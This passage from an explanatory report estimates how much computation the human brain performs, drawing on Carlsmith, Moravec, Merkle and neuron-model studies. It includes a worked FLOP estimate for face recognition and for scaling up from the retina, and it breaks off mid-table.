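Dendrites may add surprisingly little to the cost. Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which published the estimate. A neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition costs 1 FLOP, and each nonlinear operation, such as a comparison with a threshold, costs 10. If the neuron simply adds all its inputs and applies one nonlinear operation, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is

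10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches increase the computation required by only 11%. Dendrites form a tree, so the number of places where branches combine their inputs can't exceed the number of inputs. Under these assumptions, the computation required can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

This argument works best with time-step counting, which already counts all 1,000 inputs. With event counting, only one spike might arrive in a given millisecond, adding 1 FLOP. If the model still had to update 100 branches at 10 FLOP each, those updates would take 1,000 times as much computation as the spike. A program could avoid most of these updates by updating only the branch that received the spike, provided that the other branches didn't change much in the meantime.

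Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure a neuron's complexity more directly. They started with a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when it would fire. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. Its first layer combined 1,278 inputs over a window of 35 milliseconds:

1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiplications

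The other six layers needed about 3.4 million more. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network uses about 18 million FLOP for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage around them. When the researchers removed these receptors' currents from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

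Multiplying the FLOP/s per neuron by 10¹¹ neurons gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but this treats every neuron, including the small cells of the cerebellum, as a large cortical one. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is still 3,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

The result also doesn't show that one neuron can do everything a seven-layer network can. Carlsmith points out that a supercomputer can predict a hurricane, but the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that these networks can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons can do much more than they do in simple models.

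### Smaller models of the same neuron

Beniaguev's network had needed about 10 million adjustable parameters, but later work showed that much of this size came from its design. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained other models on the same data and judged their spike predictions by the same standard.

| Model | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million |
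| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM, which groups inputs by dendrite | 8,104 |

Beniaguev's network stores nothing between predictions, so it has to process past inputs again for each one. The ELM neuron instead carries information forward in about 20 memory units, each fading at its own rate. The Branch-ELM also adds up neighbouring inputs before processing them further. One version with 45 branches met the standard with only 5,329 parameters.

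This supports Amodei's argument that the tree structure of dendrites limits the computation they can add. But the Branch-ELM depended on information about which inputs were neighbours on the detailed model's dendrites, and it performed worse when that information was wrong.

Parameter counts are a reasonable guide to FLOP counts here, because Beniaguev's network performs about 9 million multiplications per millisecond with about 10 million parameters, or roughly one per parameter. If the Branch-ELM does the same, it needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s for its 8,104 parameters. That is about a thousandth of what Beniaguev's network needs and 13 times what the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs. At this rate, sixteen billion cortical neurons would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range.

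*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) combined a one-compartment model with a small artificial network. The hybrid closely matched the voltage of a detailed model of a different neuron, from the hippocampus, and ran up to 10 times faster. Human neurons may be harder to simulate than rat neurons, however. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size predicted the firing of simulated human neurons less accurately than that of simulated rat neurons. That comparison used the same kind of network as Beniaguev's, so a design with memory might narrow the gap.

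All these researchers measured how well one model imitates another. Nobody knows exactly how accurate a neuron model must be for a brain made of such models to recognise a face. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the question of which biological details are necessary as central and unresolved.

### Counting at too low a level

More detailed models usually lead to higher estimates, but the extra detail may be irrelevant to the task. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a computer chip that can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation for each transistor in every clock cycle:

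2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ cycles per second = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

This estimate is 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity. A single multiplication needs many transistors, and other transistors store or move data. The estimator would have counted the parts correctly but chosen parts that are too small.

Simulating a chip this way is slow. One group of enthusiasts simulated every transistor of the 6502, a 1970s processor that originally ran at about 1 million cycles per second. On a computer running at about 1 billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at only 1,000 cycles per second, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's cycles.

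Synapses and spikes might be too small a unit for counting the brain's operations. Many neurons may carry nearly the same information, which would make the group more reliable than any one cell. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A computer with reliable parts might need to track only those ten or so quantities. But laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and their neural activity might vary along more dimensions during harder ones.

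The factor of 200,000 doesn't apply to the brain, because it depends on how engineers designed the V100. Estimators can also choose too large a unit. For example, counting one operation per synaptic event would underestimate the computation if the brain depends on complicated processes inside each neuron.

Treating neurons in groups doesn't always lower the estimate. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) used a "neural sphere", a cluster of connected neurons, as their basic unit and estimated 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They based their theory largely on simulations of spheres with only five or ten neurons, so this figure is much more speculative than one based on synapses and firing rates.

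*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* goes further, suggesting that expressing a nervous system's speed in FLOP/s may be "at worst a mismeasurement". This criticism applies less to Carlsmith's estimate, which concerns what a computer would need rather than what the brain does.

### Distance as a unit

Merkle proposed measuring the brain's computation by the total distance its nerve impulses travel in a second, which avoids having to decide how many operations a synapse performs. Moving an impulse along an axon takes energy, so the brain's energy supply limits this distance.

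Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about 1 millimetre apart, and the impulse jumps from one gap to the next. The membrane stores electrical charge like a capacitor, and each passing impulse discharges it. Merkle estimated that a gap and the insulated stretch next to it have a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads, with an effective voltage of 0.11 volts:

energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage² = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

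Merkle put the brain's total power at 25 watts and assumed that 10 watts were available for useful computation. Dividing 10 watts by the energy per millimetre limits the total distance nerve impulses can travel to 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres (2 billion kilometres) per second. The true distance is probably shorter, since thicker axons and those without a sheath use more energy.

To compare this with other estimates, Merkle converted distance into synapse operations. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses in a row at 1 millisecond each. The signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so Merkle assumed one synapse per millimetre and arrived at 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

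This conversion includes only the synapses along a single route through the brain, but an axon has many branches, and the same spike reaches synapses on all of them. If an axon's branches total 10 centimetres in length and carry 1,000 synapses, there are ten synapses per millimetre, not one. The limit would then be 2 × 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second.

Merkle's energy limit also conflicts with his other estimate. He assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, so a limit of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second allows an average firing rate of 2 Hz, while his other estimate used 10 Hz. Merkle described the energy-based figure as only slightly smaller than the other one, and a factor of five is small for such rough estimates. But the difference matters here because Lennie later found that the brain's energy supply can't sustain an average of 10 Hz.

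### Energy spent on communication

Most of the energy the cortex spends on handling information seems to go to moving signals around. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a 2021 finding by William Levy and Victoria Calvert that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. By this measure, computation uses only about 3% of their combined energy.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, cites the same work to support a central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. But we can't calculate the number of operations from the share of energy used for computation unless we also know how much energy each operation uses. If each operation uses very little, 3% of the energy could power a great many of them.

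Computers, too, can use far more energy moving data than doing arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers may use about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), while fetching them from memory can use about 64,000 times as much. A FLOP count includes the addition but not the fetching, so a computer with enough FLOP/s to match the brain might still be unable to move data fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

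Sending signals between neurons takes a lot of energy, which is another reason to expect each neuron to do a fair amount of computation before it sends a spike. If dendrites can process their inputs locally, the brain needs fewer signals between cells. This favours values above one FLOP per synaptic event, but doesn't indicate how far above.

It may also affect how spikes are distributed among neurons. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* argues that a code with a few neurons firing vigorously uses less energy than one with many firing at low rates. That would help explain why a minority of neurons fire far more often than the rest.

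## A worked estimate for face recognition

To apply the total-operations formula to face recognition, we first need the number of neurons involved. The sizes of the visual areas suggest roughly a billion (10⁹).

### How many neurons take part

The number of neurons in the visual areas sets an upper limit on the number used in face recognition. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, note that half of the neocortex in non-human primates processes visual information. For humans, Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, counted the neurons in 101 slices of the right hemisphere of one woman's cortex. A region at the back of the brain, which includes the early visual areas, held 33.3% of the neurons, and the temporal cortex held 11.8%. If the whole cortex has 16 billion neurons,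 these regions have 5.3 billion and 1.9 billion, or 7.2 billion together. Many of these neurons do other work, such as tracking movement or processing sound, so the number that help to recognise a face should be well below 7 billion.

A face also fills only part of the visual field, and *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* notes that the number of neurons an image activates depends on its size and position. From a metre away, a face 16 centimetres wide spans about 9 degrees. Someone looking straight at it sees nearly all of it within 7 degrees of the centre of gaze. According to *Comparing retinotopic maps of children and adults reveals a late-stage change*, that central region takes up 38% of the primary visual cortex (V1). At two metres the image has a quarter of the area, but its share of V1 falls by less than three quarters, because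 far more of V1 handles the centre of gaze than the edges.

*Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* reports that the area of V1 handling the central 8 degrees of vision ranged from 832 to 1,776 mm² per hemisphere in 29 people. For the central 7 degrees, 1,000 mm² is therefore a reasonable round figure. The second visual area, V2, is about as large as V1, and the third, V3, is smaller.

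The best-known face-selective regions lie further along, on the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe. *Ultra-high resolution imaging of laminar thickness in face-selective cortex in autism* reports an average volume of about 8,139 mm³ for the right fusiform gyrus in people without autism. The table combines these sizes with the neuron densities that Ribeiro and colleagues found.

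| Region, both hemispheres | Size and density | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| V1, central 7 degrees | 2,000 mm² × 90,000 per mm² | 180 million |
| V2, central 7 degrees | 2,000 mm² × 70,000 per mm² | 140 million |
| V3 and V4, central 7 degrees | 2,000 mm² × 70,000 per mm² | 140 million |
| Fusiform gyri | 16,000 mm³ × 18,000 per mm³ | 290 million |
| Total | | 750 million |

The estimate assumes a combined area for V3 and V4, and a left fusiform gyrus as large as the right. The densities are uncertain too. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for V1, about 2.6 times the density that Ribeiro and colleagues measured. At that density, with cortex 2.5 mm thick, the first row of the table would rise to 750 million and the total to 1.3 billion. Ribeiro and colleagues' densities are probably somewhat low,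 since some tissue stuck to the blade during slicing. A billion is therefore a fair round number, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Counting only the face-selective regions would give a much smaller and rather arbitrary number. In *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) found two such regions on the fusiform gyrus in 95% of hemispheres. They deliberately used a lenient statistical threshold to draw the boundaries, and a stricter one would have made the regions smaller. The autism researchers analysed a face-selective patch of only 3 mm³, which would hold about 54,000 neurons, compared with nearly 150 million in the gyrus around it.

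The size of these regions seems to matter for face recognition. In *Gyral crowns contribute to the cortical infrastructure of human face processing*, Willbrand, Kelly and colleagues (2025) compared 22 people who had lifelong difficulty recognising faces with 25 who did not. One of the two fusiform regions was smaller in the first group, and its size correlated with scores on a face-recognition test. These results don't show how many neurons the task needs, because a correlation can't distinguish the neurons used for recognition from their neighbours.

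DiCarlo and colleagues report that a weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred neurons in the monkey temporal lobe can identify an object with high accuracy, even when its position or size changes. The same kind of sum works badly on neurons in V1, where changing an object's position or lighting can alter the responses as much as changing the object itself. Most of the computation goes into transforming the early responses into the later ones, so the estimate has to include the neurons that do this as well as the few hundred used to identify the object.

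### Checking the number of synapses

The central case assumes 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹³ in total. Dividing the neocortex's 1.64 × 10¹⁴ synapses by its 16 billion neurons gives about 10,000. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, also estimate that a neuron receives about 10,000 inputs from the previous stage of the visual system.

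That average may be too high for V1, where neurons are packed more closely. If every cubic millimetre of cortex has about 153 million synapses, as in the sample that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, a neuron has about 8,500 synapses in the temporal cortex but only 2,600 in V1.

Multiplying synapse density by volume avoids the problem because it doesn't require a neuron count. The regions in the table have a volume of about 31,000 mm³, assuming that the early visual areas are 2.5 mm thick. At 153 million synapses per cubic millimetre, they contain 4.7 × 10¹² synapses. At 660 million, the density assumed in the multi-scale model of the human cortex, they contain 2 × 10¹³. The figure of 10¹³ lies between these two estimates.

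### The central, low and high cases

The central case uses a firing rate of 1 Hz, one FLOP per synaptic event and 0.15 seconds, the estimated time to detect a face:

10⁹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses × 1 Hz × 0.15 s × 1 FLOP = 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP

At this rate, about 15% of the synapses receive a spike during the task. The other two cases use different synapse counts, firing rates and numbers of operations per event, but the same number of neurons and the same task duration.

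| Case | Synapses per neuron | Firing rate | FLOP per event | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10³ | 0.1 Hz | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Central | 10⁴ | 1 Hz | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| High | 10⁴ | 10 Hz | 100 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The brain's energy supply is too small for all its neurons to average 10 Hz, but it doesn't rule out that average for a billion visual neurons over a fraction of a second. They would average 10 Hz if a tenth of them fired at 100 Hz, as face-selective neurons often do, and the rest were silent. Rolls found that neurons responding mainly to faces make up about 20% of the visual neurons in some parts of the macaque temporal lobe and 4 to 10% in others. But each responds strongly to only a few faces, so most would be firing well below 100 Hz at any moment. An average of a few hertz seems more likely than 10.

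An artificial feedforward network uses every connection once per image, even if the input is zero. A network with one connection for each of the 10¹³ synapses would need 10¹³ multiplications, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP including the additions. Such a network has no firing rate, but using every synapse once in 0.15 seconds corresponds to a rate of 6.7 Hz, so this method gives a count between the central and high cases.

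The time could be longer or shorter than 0.15 seconds. Identifying a person takes about 0.2 seconds, which raises the central total to 2 × 10¹² FLOP. But the formula counts every neuron's spikes for the whole task, including those that temporal lobe neurons fire before any signal from the face reaches them. DiCarlo and colleagues note that the first 50 milliseconds of the temporal lobe's response, from about 100 to 150 milliseconds after the picture appears, usually contain very reliable information about the object. If each area needs only 50 milliseconds of activity, the total falls to 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

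A model can recognise faces with less computation than even the low case. Zhang and colleagues built a model of the visual pathway with four layers of 256 × 256 neurons and up to 1,000 synapses per neuron, which could learn to recognise hundreds of objects or faces. It has about 260 million synapses, so using each one once takes about 2.6 × 10⁸ multiplications, or 5.2 × 10⁸ FLOP with the additions. That is about a thirtieth of the low case. However, human vision copes with far more faces and much harder conditions than this model.

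### When the length of a step changes the total

With event counting, the length of a step doesn't affect the total. The central case has 1.5 × 10¹² events in 150 milliseconds. Shortening the step from 10 milliseconds to 5 doubles the depth from 15 steps to 30 and halves the average width from 10¹¹ events per step to 5 × 10¹⁰.

This holds only if the task time stays the same. If the brain needed exactly 15 stages and each took 5 milliseconds instead of 10, it would finish in 75 milliseconds, and half as many events would occur at the same firing rate.

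With time-step counting, the program updates all 10¹³ synapses in every interval.

| Interval | Intervals in 150 ms | Event counting | Time-step counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 15 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 ms | 150 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.5 ms | 300 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 ms | 1,500 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

With a 1-millisecond time step, the central case reaches the same total as the high case, although its neurons still fire at 1 Hz and each update still takes one FLOP. The match is a coincidence. The high case assumes ten times as many spikes as the central case and 100 times as much computation per spike, while counting by time step gives the central case 1,000 updates per spike.

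If a program counts events at the synapses but updates the neurons every millisecond with Izhikevich's model, the neurons need

10⁹ neurons × 13 FLOP × 150 time-steps ≈ 2 × 10¹² FLOP

That is slightly more than the synapses need in the central case, and brings the total to about 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP. Halving the time-step would double only the neurons' part and raise the total to 5.4 × 10¹² FLOP. In the low case, the same neuron model would need 130 times as much computation as the synapses. The low case therefore makes sense only with a very simple neuron, such as a threshold unit updated every 10 milliseconds. A billion of these units need 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which doubles the low total.

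### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Range | Total FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of counting at synapses | events, or time-steps of 1 ms | 1.5 × 10¹² to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |
| Model of the neuron | threshold unit to Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.5 × 10¹² to 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 120 |
| FLOP per event | 1 to 100 | 1.5 × 10¹² to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 |
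| Firing rate | 0.1 to 10 Hz | 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹³ | 100 |
| Neurons taking part | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ to 4.5 × 10¹² | 10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10³ to 10⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹² | 10 |
| Task time | 0.1 to 0.2 s | 1 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹² | 2 |
| Length of a step, with event counting | any | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1 |

The estimate depends most on assumptions about what a computer would have to do to replace a synapse or a neuron. Counting cells more carefully can't settle these. The task time, which researchers have measured in the most detail, hardly affects the total.

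Differences between people are also small compared with the range for the firing rate. *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision* reports that the size of V1 varied about twofold among 24 people, and that some higher areas in the parietal and frontal cortex varied more than eightfold. If the face regions vary as much as those higher areas, the number of neurons involved could differ a lot from person to person, but still by less than that range.

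### How the uncertainties combine

Suppose the four main inputs to the event-counting formula are independent, and that every value in the ranges above is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The number of neurons spans 1 order of magnitude, the number of synapses per neuron 1, the firing rate 2 and the FLOP per event 2. The estimate therefore spans 6 orders of magnitude, from about 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

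The total reaches either end only if all four inputs are extreme in the same direction, which is unlikely. For independent quantities, the variances add. A quantity spread evenly over a width of w has a variance of w²/12, so

variance = (1² + 2² + 2² + 1²) ÷ 12 = 0.83

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 0.91 orders of magnitude. For a bell curve, a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, which is 3.6 orders of magnitude here. An exact calculation gives 3.5. The interval runs from about 8 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

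The middle of the interval is about 5 × 10¹² FLOP, three times the central case. The central case uses the highest value for synapses per neuron but the lowest for FLOP per event, and the low FLOP value has the larger effect.

The same method shows which research would help most. Knowing the exact number of neurons would narrow the interval only from 3.6 orders of magnitude to 3.4, while knowing the exact number of FLOP per event would narrow it to 2.8.

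The inputs are not fully independent. Carlsmith notes that if synapses perform complicated work that no one can simplify, dendrites probably do too, so a high number of operations per event would come with a high number per neuron. He also suspects that experts who favour simple models of one process favour them for the others, so if they are wrong, several inputs could be too low at once. If all four inputs in the formula rose and fell together, the 95% interval would be 5.7 orders of magnitude wide.

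The neuron count and the firing rate both depend on how "taking part" is defined. A strict definition includes only the few neurons that respond strongly, so their firing rate is high, while a loose one includes many neurons with a low average rate. Ten million neurons firing at 100 Hz produce a billion spikes per second, as do a billion neurons firing at 1 Hz. The product is therefore more reliable than either number alone, provided that both follow the same definition. Combining the loose definition's billion neurons with the strict definition's 100 Hz would make the total 100 times too high.

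The most important shared assumption is the formula itself. The interval of 3.6 orders of magnitude is valid only if synaptic events are the right thing to count. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a computer would instead have to update every synapse every millisecond, the chance that the true total lies above 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP would rise from 2.5% to about 12%. The formula could also overestimate the total, for example if a computer could replace thousands of redundant neurons with a few variables. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval suggests, but the four inputs are not enough to calculate how much wider.

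### Stored knowledge of faces

The estimate treats a person's knowledge of a friend's face as stored in the strengths of the synapses. A computer would need memory to hold these strengths, but a stored value requires no operations until the computer uses it. The formula already counts each use as a synaptic event, so adding operations for stored knowledge would count them twice.

Knowing more people need not add much computation either. Rolls estimates that 20 face-selective neurons could distinguish 768 faces with 50% accuracy and that 25 could distinguish 3,072, so five extra neurons quadruple the number of faces. At that rate, 35 neurons could distinguish about 49,000. If only 5% of the neurons in an area are face-selective, a cell that takes its inputs at random needs 700 inputs to include 35 from face-selective neurons. If the brain had a separate cell for each of 1,000 acquaintances,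 with 700 inputs each, using every input once would take 700,000 operations, less than a millionth of the central total.

The estimate for a single recognition excludes the computation used to learn the faces. At 10¹³ synaptic events per second, the visual neurons in the central case would process about 2 × 10²¹ events in ten years of waking life, more than a billion times as many as in one recognition. These events belong in an estimate of what it takes to create such a system. If they were instead spread over the next 50 years of seeing, they would raise the estimate for each recognition by only a fifth.

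### The rest of the brain

The central case involves about 6% of the cortex's neurons and 1% of the brain's. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so the 10¹³ in the central case would be 3 to 6% of them. Including every synapse in the brain, at the same 1 Hz for 0.15 seconds, would give 2.7 to 4.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, 18 to 32 times the central total.

Most of the extra activity has little to do with the face. While looking at a friend, a person also keeps their balance, listens and plans what to say. Carlsmith cites rare cases of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence seemed only mildly affected, if at all, though other researchers dispute some of these reports. He still includes the cerebellum in his whole-brain estimate, which has to cover everything people can do, because tasks such as calligraphy may depend on it. An estimate for face recognition alone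 can leave out the cerebellum but has to include the temporal lobe, since damage there can cause very specific difficulties in recognising objects.

Other parts are harder to classify. According to Rolls, the temporal visual areas send signals to the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which link what a person sees to rewards, and to the hippocampus, which helps form memories of events. A person may need some of these regions to recall a friend's name or where they last met. If recognising someone includes recalling such facts, it takes longer than 0.2 seconds and involves more neurons. Doubling both the time and the number of neurons would quadruple the total, a smaller change than raising the firing rate from 1 to 10 Hz.

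Neurons in the visual areas fire occasionally even when there is nothing to see, so some of their spikes would have occurred without the face. An estimate of the extra work that a face causes should exclude these spikes, but they probably belong in an estimate of what a computer must do, because background activity affects how quickly neurons respond.

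## Scaling up from the retina

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to take a part of the nervous system whose job a computer program can already do, measure how much computation the program uses, and multiply by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. This avoids having to decide how many operations a synapse or neuron performs. The best-known estimate of this kind starts from the retina.

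### Moravec's estimate

Each of the million or so fibres that leave the retina carries signals from one patch of the image. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each signal as the detection of an edge or of motion. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and he assumed that the retina processes ten images per second:

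10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec estimated that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the human retina. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. He predicted that cheap computers would reach this speed in the 2020s.

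Moravec offered two weak checks on his estimate. One used Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if the brain were capable of a billion MIPS, an efficiency of 1/300 would fit just as well.

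The other check compares memory with speed. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS of estimated speed, which is the usual ratio in computers. Moravec explains that computers stayed near this ratio because it suited customers, so the match is poor evidence about brains.

### Testing the premises

Ten images per second is probably too low. Carlsmith notes that people stop seeing separate images at about that rate, but that Moravec knew they can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. Using 50 would raise the retina's total to 5 × 10⁹.

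The factor of 100,000 for the brain's size relative to the retina is probably much too high. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar gave an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres. Moravec's area is far too small, but Sarpeshkar's is too large, because an eyeball 2.4 centimetres across has a surface of only 18 square centimetres. If the retina lines two thirds of the eyeball, it covers 12 square centimetres and has a volume of 0.19 to 0.6 cubic centimetres, depending on which thickness is right. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is then 2,500 to 7,800 times as large. With Moravec's other numbers unchanged, the brain would need 2.5 to 7.8 × 10¹² instructions per second.

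Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to different light levels, anticipates the position of moving objects and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) puts the number of ganglion cell types in the macaque at 23 to 32. Cells of a single type can also do two different jobs. *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type* (Deny, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the rat retina, cells near a moving object signalled its position, while the responses of distant cells of the same type hardly depended on its position.

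These extra functions don't add fibres, so they raise the estimate only if each output takes more than 100 instructions. If each took 1,000, the retina would need 10¹⁰ instructions per second. Sarpeshkar reached about the same figure by assuming at least one multiplication at each of a billion synapses, 12 times per second.

### Models that predict spikes

Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells, and Carlsmith based new estimates on two of them. One comes from *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (Batty, Merel and colleagues, 2017), which trained recurrent networks on the responses of primate cells to natural images. Recurrent networks carry information forward from one time-step to the next. A cell responds somewhat differently each time it receives the same stimulus, so no model can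 predict its response perfectly. According to Carlsmith, these networks captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

The other is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image. Carlsmith used a 2019 version of the work that became *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed salamander retinas greyscale photographs, each shown as a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The photographs jittered to imitate small eye movements and changed every second. The researchers trained the networks on about 54 minutes of responses and reported results for 26 cells. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between a cell's own average responses in different sets of trials.

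The networks also reproduced effects that were not in their training data. When a flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells fire a burst when they would have responded to it. Networks trained on natural scenes did the same, but networks trained on random black-and-white patterns did not.

These tests covered a narrow range of conditions. The average brightness never changed, and 17 of the 26 cells were of one type. The network could use only the previous 400 milliseconds, so it could not reproduce slower adaptation. Later models have filled some of these gaps. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* describes a model that captures correlations between cells, which Carlsmith had listed as missing. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation to natural stimulus statistics* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) applied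 convolutional networks to primate cells. Virgili and Marre cite that work as evidence that such models can still generalise poorly beyond their training data.

Experts disagreed in 2020 about how close the field was to a complete model. Stephen Baccus, who led the salamander research, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* that full models were in sight and that a fairly small network would probably be enough. E.J. Chichilnisky, who develops artificial retinas, was more cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*. His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from roughly 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might not be enough data.

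### From one cell to a whole retina

Baccus and his colleagues counted the operations in the convolutional network. Its first layer has eight types of unit at each of 36 × 36 positions. Each unit combines 15 × 15 squares of the image over 40 time points, with a multiplication and an addition for each value and one more operation for the threshold:

(15 × 15 × 40 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 ≈ 187 million FLOP

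The second layer takes 10.5 million FLOP, and the output for one ganglion cell takes about 11,000. The total is 197 million FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Each ganglion cell added to a network requires only 11,000 more FLOP per update, because all the cells share the network's first two layers. The estimate for a million ganglion cells therefore depends on how many share each network.

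| Cells sharing one network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10, typical of an experiment | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 676, one per position in the second layer | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 2,500, one per square of the image | 9 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹² |

Carlsmith chose 2,500 cells, while admitting to having no clear way to pick that number, and rounded the result to 10¹³ FLOP/s. Counting the retina's inputs supports a figure of about this size. In bright light, the retina relies mainly on its 5 million cone receptors. Covering them would take 2,000 networks with 2,500 inputs each, which would need about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in total.

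The recurrent network takes in a patch of 31 × 31 pixels and has two layers of 50 units. Each unit also receives the previous outputs of its own layer:

(31 × 31 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 = 55,550 multiplications

Including additions, the network uses about 1.1 × 10⁵ FLOP every 0.83 milliseconds, or 1.3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed one network per ganglion cell, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. That is probably too high for this model, because Batty and colleagues designed their networks to share features across cells.

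### From the retina to the brain

The next step is to decide in what sense the brain is larger than the retina. Carlsmith compares several possibilities.

| Basis for scaling | Factor | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the convolutional network's 10¹³ | From the recurrent network's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
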